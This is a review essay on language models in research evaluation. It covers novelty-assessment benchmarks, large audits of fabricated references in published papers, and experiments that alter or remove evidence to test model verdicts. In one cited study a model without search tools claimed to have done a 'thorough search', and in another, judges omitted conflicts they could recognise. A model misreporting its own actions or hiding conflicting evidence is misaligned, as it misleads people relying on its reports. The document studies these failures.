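The system's search relies heavily on the papers a submission cites, so it may miss a paper that disproves a claim of novelty if the authors did not know of it or chose not to cite it. Afzal and colleagues checked this on 100 submissions by removing the cited papers and keeping only the keyword results. The new list of the ten most relevant papers shared just 32% of its entries with the original.

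Other systems follow the same general design. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that compares each contribution with retrieved papers and keeps the evidence traceable. *NoveltyScope* (2026) reports that four scoring roles produced lower errors than a single model, but on only 50 samples.

### Why retrieval lowered some scores in NovBench

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a natural language processing conference. Each model read the sentences from a paper's introduction that describe what is new, then wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty. In one condition, the model also received retrieved text.

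*Relevance* rates how well the comments match the sentences from the introduction, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Coverage* is the share of the human reviewers' points that the model also made. *Correctness* compares only the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments. It equals 1 − ½Σ|p − t|, where p and t are the model's and the reviewers' shares of each type. Suppose 60% of the reviewers' comments are positive, 10% neutral and 30% negative, while the model's are 80%, 10% and 10%. Correctness is then 1 − ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.8, even if the model praised the wrong things.

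| Model | Relevance, without → with retrieval | Coverage | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.70 → 3.45 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 3.28 → 3.23 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.47 → 3.51 | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.59 |

Retrieval lowered relevance for 17 of the 19 models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text misled the models and distracted them from the paper's own contribution.

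A less worrying possibility is that a model's relevance score drops because the model has started to behave more like a human reviewer. Relevance scores are higher for comments that stay close to the paper's introduction, and comparing the paper with earlier work means moving away from it. Human reviewers scored 2.79, below 15 of the 19 models without retrieval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to reviewers making broader judgements from their own knowledge instead of restating the paper's claims. NovBench's results can't show which explanation is right, because none of its measures checks a comment against the earlier literature.

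The highest coverage by any model was 0.27, so even the best model missed nearly three-quarters of the points that reviewers made about novelty.

### Judges that see only the final text

Li and Chen (2026) argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that a judge that reads only a proposal's claim to be new has no basis for telling whether the researcher searched the literature, because the claim can be worded the same either way. They add that such a judge can reward authors for hiding earlier work, since citing the closest predecessor gives the judge a reason to call the proposal unoriginal. In a small pilot, their judge counted a proposal's own citation against its novelty.

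They then ran a blind test with 26 research ideas. For each idea, a model wrote up the next version that the authors had actually carried out, leaving out the results. The same model wrote an improved version of the original idea without searching or testing anything. A newer model chose between the two, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the texts was reversed.

On overall quality, the judge preferred the authors' version in 13 pairs and the untested rewrite in 10. On novelty alone, the judge did better than one might expect from the argument, choosing the authors' version in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3.

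Li and Chen next had a judge extract the novelty claims from both texts and search for earlier papers on each. The novelty result shifted towards the rewrites, which the judge preferred in 13 pairs, against nine for the originals. The judge's explanations suggest that the search counted against the originals because their claims were specific and belonged to a crowded field, so it found similar work. Several claims in the rewrites were too general to match any particular paper, and the judge accepted them as novel.

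The same could easily happen outside computer science. A paper that claims "the hippocampus shrinks within six months of a first episode of depression" will match any earlier study that found this, and will then look less original than a paper that offers "a new perspective on brain changes in depression," which matches no particular study.

The experimental evidence for this effect is thin. The two judges gave opposite verdicts on only four pairs, and although all four moved towards the rewrite, that could be chance (p = 0.125). Carrying out an idea also doesn't make it more novel, so the authors' version was not necessarily the right choice. Whatever the experiment shows, a search that cannot match a claim has not tested it.

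Li and Chen recommend that a judge record such a claim as unsupported rather than unrefuted. This is sensible, but a specific finding that is new will also match nothing. A reader needs the claim's wording and the search record to tell the two cases apart.

Model judges may also favour novelty claims written by models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model-written research questions with questions reconstructed from published computer science papers. Model judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel, and preferred them even more strongly when they saw both kinds together. Experts preferred the questions from the papers and found many of the model-written ones narrow or tied too closely to one source. The scoring made it easier for the model judges to prefer model-written questions, because it compared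 the best of five with a single question from a paper, but this does not explain why the experts disagreed.

### Models that have the earlier paper in front of them

False novelty claims can have causes other than a failed search. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the paper that introduced a method and asked them to write a research proposal involving that method. For comparison, the models also wrote proposals after being given a different paper on the same topic. The main analysis covers 30 research ideas and three model families (Qwen, GLM and Kimi).

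Human annotators could assess 175 of the proposals written with the earlier paper. Of these, 137 identified the paper as relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the method. A proposal could cite the paper and describe the method accurately but still present the method as a new invention, and a citation audit might pass every reference in it.

Some proposals instead claimed novelty for another feature of the design. Annotators found 71 such features and compared them with the same earlier paper. It contained 37 of them, 24 differed from anything in it, and 10 were unclear. The models had seen only an excerpt, so they may have been unable to know about some of the 37. The annotators compared the other 24 with only that one paper, which doesn't establish that nobody had reported them.

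Du and colleagues also developed RINI, a procedure for correcting these claims. A model finds the statements that claim the method as new and links them to passages in the earlier paper. It checks whether anything else claimed as new is also in that paper, then makes at most four small edits. They compared three procedures on 240 proposals that needed correction.

| Procedure | Successfully corrected |
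|---|---|
| The model revises without the earlier paper | 11.7% |
| The model revises with the earlier paper | 39.1% |
| RINI, with the same earlier paper | 72.2% |

RINI and direct revision had the same evidence, so RINI's advantage must come from its procedure. Both were also told that the earlier paper had established the method. In ordinary use, somebody would first have to find that paper and recognise the overlap, and the 72.2% doesn't measure either step.

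### Beyond computer science

All of these tests use computer science papers, mostly on machine learning and language processing. The field is unusually convenient for such tests because its papers are often free to read, authors normally list their contributions in the introduction, and much of the novelty is in methods, which abstracts usually name.

In laboratory and field sciences, the novelty may instead be a measurement in another tissue, species or place. An abstract can omit this detail, as many did for the molecular interactions in ProClaim-eval. Older or paywalled papers also make the search harder, as they did in the Spanish plume searches. An ecologist checking whether anyone has recorded a beetle in a certain valley may also need museum catalogues and local survey reports, which an academic search engine may not cover.

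In every field, showing that earlier work exists is different from showing that it does not. Models probably also misattribute earlier work in other subjects, since nothing about that error seems specific to computing. But a model's rate of agreement with ICLR reviewers is a poor guide to how often it would be right in saying that nobody has measured the hippocampus in a rare disease. For such statements, the rates from computer science are more likely to be too high than too low, because the relevant papers are harder to find and their abstracts are less likely to include the relevant detail.

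## Fabricated and inaccurate references in published papers

Authors who write with a language model sometimes keep the references it suggests without looking them up, and some of those references reach preprint servers and journals. Two audits from May 2026, one across many fields and the other in biomedicine, searched published papers and preprints for references to works that don't exist. Authors, and often editors and reviewers, had a chance to remove errors before the audits, so the rates should be much lower than in tests that prompt a model directly.

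### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

The researchers looked up each reference's title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They allowed small differences, such as up to three wrong characters or a missing subtitle, and found 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed items that were not academic publications, such as news articles, and corrected titles that software had extracted badly. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% still unmatched after this step.

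A reference that is still unmatched may be invented, but it may also have a garbled title or cite an article in an obscure journal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore estimated an overall hallucination rate instead of classifying individual references. They assumed that unmatched references from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were ordinary errors, and they attributed the later increase to language models. Their regression can be written as U = α + ε(t) + γ(j) + η, where U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 otherwise, α is a constant, γ(j) adjusts for the journal or other venue being cited, and η is the remaining error. The estimated hallucination rate in month t is ε(t), the change since November 2022 in the share of references that are unmatched, after adjusting for venue.

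Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 1.3% in a later month, with the same mix of venues. The estimated rate of invented references is then 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000, although the estimate does not show which ones they are.

This method would also count unmatched references from any other source that grew after 2022. Language models are still the most likely main cause, because the rate was higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more such signs. Other features of the method make the estimate too low. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, and according to the supplement by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, an invented title also passes if Google Scholar finds it in at least three records.

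The data ended in August 2025, so the researchers extended the monthly numbers with an exponential curve and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 in the four collections. Because this is a projection of an estimated excess, "roughly 150,000" would better reflect its precision.

### Where the invented references are

| Collection | Estimated share of references that were invented, August 2025 | Rise in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with at least 50% unmatched |
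|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 1.4 points | less than 0.1 points |

Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones. A reader who looks up two or three references in such a paper will probably find them all. Papers whose references were mostly unmatched became noticeably more common only on SSRN.

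The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. They were also higher for small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central they had 27% fewer. Among biomedical journals, rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, but in between they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

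Screening removed only a minority of the invented references. ArXiv's moderators rejected a disproportionate share of the papers that contained them, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still appeared on the site. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

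### The *Lancet* audit and its units

Topaz and colleagues (2026) reported the biomedical audit in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. According to The Decoder, they checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated.

News reports give the increase in two different units. Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese interview with Topaz, reports that fabricated references rose from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference.

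| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | not reported |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The "57 per 10,000" is therefore the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, not a share of papers or of references. This number rose more than twelvefold, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold, because affected papers in 2026 contained about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

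A similar confusion affects the comparison of review articles with other papers. Lin gives 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. But the totals give an overall rate of 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which would be consistent with those figures only if nearly every paper were a review. The figures make sense if they count papers with fabricated references, for which the overall rate is 11.4 per 10,000. Either way, the rate is about 57% higher for reviews than for other papers, which matters because guideline writers rely on reviews.

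Lin also reports that the detection system was 91% accurate after human checking. This is almost certainly its *precision*, the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, in which case about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. It cannot be the share of all 97.1 million references that the system judged correctly, because that would mean 8.7 million errors. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated precision but not *recall*, the share of all fabricated references that the system found.

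Topaz and colleagues could have missed many invented references. With about 39 checked references per paper, their rate of 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers is about 0.014% of references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, nearly 20 times as high, even though it is for an earlier month. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which invented references often lack. The *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum and as evidence of a trend.

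At the time of the audit, journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of these papers were recent and journals can take months to act, so the share may fall. But anyone who published an affected paper in 2023 or 2024 had ample time to notice an invented reference and report it.

Topaz and colleagues list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers, as possible causes of the increase alongside language models. In the interview with Lin, Topaz adds changes in indexing rules and peer review. The timing fits language models, since the rise steepened in mid-2024 and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Some cases suggest that a paper mill used a language model. For example, two author names recurred across 11 papers that one journal published within a year, with 15 fabricated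 references on unrelated subjects.

Topaz had the idea for the audit after missing a false reference that a chatbot had inserted while polishing a commentary. Topaz had checked the reference list, but a journal editor caught the error.

### Errors in citing real papers

Human authors have long cited real papers for claims the papers do not make. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies comparing citing sentences with the cited papers. They estimated that 25.4% of quotations (statements attributed to a source, verbatim or not) contained an error, and that 11.9% contained a major one, such as a claim the source contradicts or does not support.

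Their 2025 update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. Its estimates are lower, at 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones. It found no significant improvement over time, so the difference probably comes from the choice of studies.

If the major quotation error rate was still 8.0% in August 2025, a citation in a biomedical paper was about 30 times as likely to have a major quotation error as to be invented. The comparison is rough, because error rates vary widely between studies and most of the evidence predates ChatGPT. In Jeong's test of model answers, 10% to 16% of real citations did not support the claim, which is not far from the rate of major errors among human authors. The claims and graders were too different to tell whether models or human authors cite more accurately.

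Accurate citations can also mislead if authors choose them selectively. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped a network of 242 papers and 675 citations that dealt with one belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The belief was that the protein beta-amyloid, better known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle and injures it.

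Greenberg identified three ways the belief gained authority that the data did not justify. Authors cited experiments that supported it and neglected those that weakened or refuted it (*citation bias*). Papers with no new data on the question cited one another, so the number of apparently supportive papers grew much faster than the evidence (*amplification*). Some authors also cited a hypothesis as though it were an established fact (one form of *invention*).

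Any person or language model that judged the claim by counting the papers that endorse it would have found strong support. They would have discovered the problem only by tracing the claim back to the original data.

### A new kind of error or more of an old one

Topaz told Lin that older citation errors were mostly careless mistakes in citing real articles, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding. An AI-generated reference may be to an article that doesn't exist, even though the format is correct, the named authors are real experts and the date is plausible.

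Longreads (2026) quotes a report in *Nature* in which Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, uses the term "Frankenstein" citations for fabricated references that combine parts of genuine publications. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that names in hallucinated references were less likely than usual to match a real author, but the real authors they did match had 69% more publications than authors cited in comparable real references. A prolific author's name is therefore little reassurance that a reference exists.

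Non-existent references are older than chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced one that names real researchers as its authors and appears in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates a separate entry for some cited works that it cannot match to a paper. An author who searches for an invented title may find such an entry and take it as proof that the work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that the share of references that have such an entry but no real publication has risen steeply since 2024.

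*On citations, AI, and 'not reading'* (2025), a blog post from Birkbeck, University of London, argues that the underlying problem is the use of citations as a signal, without regard to what the source says, rather than AI. The two audits partly fit this argument. An author who copies an unread reference from another paper's list will usually cite a real publication, which may or may not support the sentence, whereas one who copies a reference from a chatbot may cite a publication that doesn't exist. Both are equally careless, but language models have made references to nonexistent publications, which used to be rare, much more common.

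### Whether invented references are disappearing

On November 28, 2026, Retraction Watch published its weekly list of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), under a headline saying that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The headline was most likely based on *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which appeared on November 2 and was still in the news that week. Queen and Zou repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

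Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) puts the rate for the best current models at or near zero.

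Queen and Zou classify the finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the problem could persist under that label, and they note that some models still invent references. The result also depends on what the model is asked to do. GPT-5.3, an older model, still invented many references on the specialised topics that Seifi and Seyfi chose, and nobody seems to have given the newest models the same task.

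Even if new models stopped inventing references altogether, the rate of invented references in published papers would take time to fall, because authors continue to use older and cheaper models and a paper submitted today may appear half a year later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the rate was levelling off in data to August 2025, and the *Lancet* audit found its highest rate in early 2026. Neither audit covers papers written with the models that Queen and Zou praise. If their result holds in ordinary use, the rate in new papers should peak and then fall. Repeating either audit could test this. The invented references already in print will remain until journals correct them.

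### What a check of the reference list misses

Both audits start from the reference list, so neither can detect a claim that the literature supports a finding if the claim has no citation. They also miss cases where a real paper is cited for a finding it does not report. For example, neither would flag the ENIGMA meta-analysis if an author cited it as evidence of smaller hippocampi in first-episode depression.

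Zhao, Wang and colleagues consider citations that misrepresent a real paper more common than invented ones and harder to detect. To find them, someone has to read both the citing sentence and the source, as researchers did for thousands of citations in the quotation-error studies. Invented references can be found with a title search, which can cover millions of citations.

The researchers also found signs that models influence the choice of real references. In papers with unmatched references, the real references favour prominent authors more than the references in comparable papers do. The invented references show the same bias. The researchers suggest that a model recommended many of the real references too, although the citing authors' own habits could also explain the pattern. If newer models replace invented references with real papers that do not support the sentence, the rates in both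 audits will fall even though the claims are no better supported.

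## Experiments that change the evidence and watch the verdict

To find out where a model's verdict came from, researchers change or remove the evidence and ask the same question again. An audit of references cannot show whether the model used the papers it cites, because it examines only the finished answer.

Suppose a model reads a passage reporting the ENIGMA result that patients with first-episode depression had hippocampi not detectably different in size from those of controls. The model answers that the literature does not support smaller hippocampi in these patients. A researcher then edits the passage to report a clear reduction. If the model gives the same answer, it did not draw that answer from the passage. If the answer changes, the passage affected it, although the model may have relied too readily on the edited text.

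Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this effect. *RAG-Stress* (2026) describes a stricter test. Researchers change one assertion so that it supports a particular wrong answer, then count how often the model switches to that answer on questions it had answered correctly closed-book. This separates errors caused by the edit from those the model made because it never knew the answer or made an unrelated mistake.

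Some verdicts also change when the evidence stays the same. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) sent the same prompts to the open model gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services and got different verdicts on 62 of 279 claims (22%). An experiment that changes the evidence therefore needs a control that reruns the unchanged prompts, or an effect too large to be noise.

### Removing the sentences behind a verdict

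In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the evidence in stages, which they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The model receives a claim and numbered sentences, answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and lists the sentences it relied on. Software deletes those sentences, and the model judges the claim again from what is left. The researchers did this four times for each claim. Once the relevant evidence is gone, the right answer is "not enough information", even if the original verdict was correct.

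Let a₀ be the share of claims on which the model's first verdict matches the correct label, and aᵣ the share on which it still gives that label after r removals. The ratio aᵣ/a₀ is the share of the original accuracy that remains. For a model that depends entirely on the evidence, this ratio should end at zero. The table gives the ratio for FEVER, a set of general claims checked against Wikipedia, and for SciFact, a set of scientific claims checked against research paper abstracts.

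| Model | FEVER, after one removal | FEVER, after four | SciFact, after one removal | SciFact, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 26% | less than 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |

For scientific claims, Deng and colleagues go too far when they conclude that these models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. Three of the four models lost most of their SciFact accuracy after one removal, and all four lost nearly all of it after four removals. Some verdicts that stayed the same after the first removal were also justified, because the models had listed only 63% to 75% of the sentences that annotators considered relevant, so good evidence could remain in the text.

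The FEVER results fit the conclusion better, at least for GPT-4o mini and Llama. Many FEVER claims concern well-known facts, such as where the band Queen formed. A model can judge these from its training more easily than it can judge specialised scientific claims. All four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Further training made the verdicts much less dependent on the evidence. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama on FEVER claims and their evidence, its accuracy on SciFact rose from 82.7% to 90.0%, but 85% of that accuracy survived all four removals. One likely reason is that "not enough information" was never the right answer in the training examples, so the model may have stopped using it.

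The researchers then paired each training example with a copy that lacked the relevant evidence and had "not enough information" as the right answer. After this training, SciFact accuracy was 89.4%, and none of that accuracy remained after four removals. Accuracy on a set of climate claims was lower than after ordinary training, at 74.9% compared with 84.5%. The two versions of Llama had almost the same accuracy on SciFact but used the evidence very differently, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

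### Verdicts with no documents at all

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but first gave it no evidence. The 500 claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, mostly about politics and public life rather than science. Without evidence, the model answered "Not Enough Evidence" on 47% of them and reached another verdict on the rest from training alone. With documents from a search, it answered "Not Enough Evidence" on only 2.4%, less often than human annotators, who used that label for 35 claims (7%).

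One of the answers describes a search that never took place. The claim was that the actor Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The model, which had no search tool, wrote that it had found no credible sources "after conducting a thorough search". A scientist who read the same words about a finding would mistake them for a report on the literature.

Bakke and Heggelund also tested whether a slanted search changes the verdict. In the fact-checking system they studied, a model writes an imaginary article about the claim, and software uses the article as a search query. They asked the model for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. It sometimes refused to write supporting articles, for example for the claim that 5G causes Covid-19. Any two versions shared only 42% to 56% of their combined search results, but the share of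 claims receiving each verdict shifted by no more than 4 percentage points from the unmodified system.

Bakke and Heggelund take this as a sign that the final step is robust. The results may also have been stable because the different documents contained much the same information, or because the comparison uses totals instead of individual verdicts, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Training knowledge alone can't explain the stability, because verdicts with and without documents matched on only 31% of claims.

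### Contradictory reports from twelve laboratories

Two papers with opposite results contradict each other only if they studied comparable things. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, September 2026) tested whether models work out which findings are comparable, and whether expected biology influences the result. Of the experiments in this group, it bears most directly on how models weigh scientific reports.

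They explain the task with three laboratories, A, B and C, which repeat some of one another's experiments under the same conditions. The true effect therefore has the same direction in both laboratories that run an experiment. But a copying accident may have reversed every result in a laboratory's records, so increases appear as decreases. For each laboratory, x is 1 if its records are reversed and 0 if they are intact. If two laboratories report the same direction for an experiment, either both sets of records are reversed or neither is.

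Suppose A and B agree on one experiment, B and C agree on another, and A and C disagree on a third. In symbols, x_A ⊕ x_B = 0, x_B ⊕ x_C = 0 and x_A ⊕ x_C = 1, where ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 0 for equal values and 1 for different ones. The first two constraints imply that A and C have the same value, but the third requires them to differ. No set of values satisfies all three constraints, so the task is to satisfy as many as possible.

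| Laboratories with reversed records | A same as B | B same as C | A different from C | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all three | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Only C, or A and B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Only A, or B and C | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Only B, or A and C | No | No | No | 0 |

Six of the eight possible answers tie for first place here. The real task has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints, of which 22 come from shared experiments and two from laboratories whose status the model is told. Each of the 48 cases has a single best answer, which satisfies 23 constraints. The runner-up satisfies 22, and none of the other 4,094 possible answers satisfies more than 21.

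The researchers then turned the 22 shared experiments into 44 short laboratory reports, without marking which reports belonged together. In one version, the runner-up fits expected biology much better than the best answer. For example, two laboratories report that poly(I:C), a substance that imitates viral RNA, lowered the activity of the immune gene CXCL10, although biologists would expect it to raise that activity. Assuming that both laboratories' records are reversed restores the expected rise, even if other experiments count against that assumption.

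In the other version, both laboratories report a rise. The two laboratories agree in both versions, so the constraint stays the same. By reversing selected pairs of reports, the researchers removed the biological preference for the runner-up without changing the logic. They also ran the first version with a request to put the evidence into formal terms, and again with an added sentence saying that two laboratories had performed each experiment.

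| Model | Constraints stated directly | Reports favouring the runner-up | Reports with no preference | Favouring the runner-up, request to formalise | The same, with the pairing mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 31 | 37 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 13 | 29 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 13 | 38 | 21 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 15 | 38 | 27 | 33 |
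| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 0 | 33 | 4 | 30 |

The table shows how often each model found the best answer in 48 cases. When the constraints were stated directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the reports favoured the runner-up, Opus 5 fell to 27%, and it rose to 79% when the researchers removed that preference. Most of its errors followed that preference. It chose the runner-up 34 times when the biology favoured that answer and once when it did not. With the same change, GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 65% to 77%, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.21).

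Mentioning the pairing to Opus 5, without identifying the pairs, raised its score from 44% to 92%. Much of its difficulty was therefore probably in recognising which results to compare, and expected biology influenced its answers more when the comparison was unclear. Zeevi and colleagues recorded only the final answers, so they could not observe these steps. A cue does not always help, since the models that judged brain-imaging findings endorsed confounded results despite a written warning.

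GPT-5.6 Terra chose the runner-up in 34 cases, as often as Opus 5, so the difference between the two main models is not simply one between companies. The effect of biology was larger on average for the three Claude models. However, Terra and GPT-5.5 found the best answer in only 73% of cases even when the constraints were stated directly, so their other results are harder to interpret.

Zeevi and colleagues caution that following the constraints more closely is not always better science. Established biology is also evidence, and a scientist who reads that poly(I:C) lowered CXCL10 has good reason to suspect a mistake. The runner-up is still wrong within the puzzle, because it breaks two constraints and the instructions allowed for only one inconsistent relation, but real literature has no such rule. The reports are also synthetic, and the "expected" directions came from a language model and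 were not independently checked.

A model is most likely to misstate the literature's support for a finding when the finding is surprising. If several comparable studies found larger hippocampi in some group of patients, a model might treat those results as errors or as unrelated, and report that the literature shows the usual reduction in size.

### Trials of treatments that make no sense

In other experiments, models accepted evidence that they should have questioned. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the dataset based on Cochrane reviews, and the trial reports needed to answer them. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unsuitable medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A report on a blood-pressure drug could become a report on heroin, with its results unchanged.

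Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the altered questions. Without the reports, they chose "Uncertain" more often for the strange treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even for the strange treatments. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped a little, but every model's average rate of "Uncertain" was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the strange treatments than for the real ones.

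The models' written reasoning shows two ways they accepted impossible details. One model set out to calculate the results for the "ladder" arm of a trial without commenting on the word. Another suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

A model can reasonably follow the reports when the treatment's name is a made-up word, since real drugs often have unfamiliar names and the questions were about what the given studies showed. Following them is a clear failure when the treatment is poison and the answer includes no warning. Mo and colleagues show that a verdict can depend on the evidence and still be a bad judgement, but they do not argue that models should distrust documents in general.

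These results seem to conflict with those of Zeevi and colleagues, where the model's expectations about biology outweighed the reports. This may be because prior belief has more influence when the text leaves more to infer. Each trial report directly states how the treatment performed, while in the laboratory task the model has to work out which of 44 reports to compare. The two experiments used different models, and neither varied both how much the reader had to infer and how plausible the finding was.

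### Evidence that points both ways

A model can also read both sides of a dispute and report only one. Xu tested this in June 2026 on 150 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting or selectively presented evidence. Model judges received the annotators' evidence, so a failed search could not explain their errors. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu calls it a "cherry-pick override" when a judge chooses "supports" or "refutes" for a claim labelled "conflicting".

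One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel answered either "supports" or "refutes" on 18.7% of the 150 claims.

| Judge | Chose a side, detailed instructions | Chose a side, brief labels only |
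|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The detailed instructions defined conflicting evidence, told the judge not to reduce it to one side, and gave three worked examples. When given only a short explanation of each label, all four judges chose a side on most of the claims. People who ask a chatbot whether the literature supports a finding rarely define "conflicting" first, so the second column is probably closer to ordinary use.

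Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Both models seldom reported a conflict where the evidence was one-sided. So in about two-thirds of these errors, the model could recognise the conflict but left it out of its verdict. The other two judges failed a check on whether the question worked for them.

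Asking the judge to list the evidence on each side first only partly fixed the problem. It lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 29.3% to 18.0%, but it also raised how often the model called one-sided evidence conflicting, from 9% to 20% of cases.

In a further test, Xu created conflicts by combining a supporting sentence with a refuting one from a different version of the same Wikipedia article. The four judges labeled 24% to 38% of these claims as either supported or refuted. Some of those choices may have been sensible, since the later version could have replaced an outdated fact.

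The labels in the main test are also uncertain. When two people relabelled 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different ones. The rates therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, and an unknown part of that disagreement may be reasonable. The claims are general, but the models tested on Cochrane reviews showed a similar tendency, seldom choosing "uncertain effect".

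### Moving a citation with planted words

The remaining experiments change the evidence and track what the model cites instead of its verdict. In one example, a model cited the summary of a Batman episode instead of a passage about Heath Ledger after four words were copied into the summary. Wallat and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to test for post-rationalisation.

The test used Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite documents, and general questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model cited the document with the planted words in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. The often-repeated figure of "up to 57% of citations" comes from the version with relevant documents, and does not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalised. The model is also now more than two years old.

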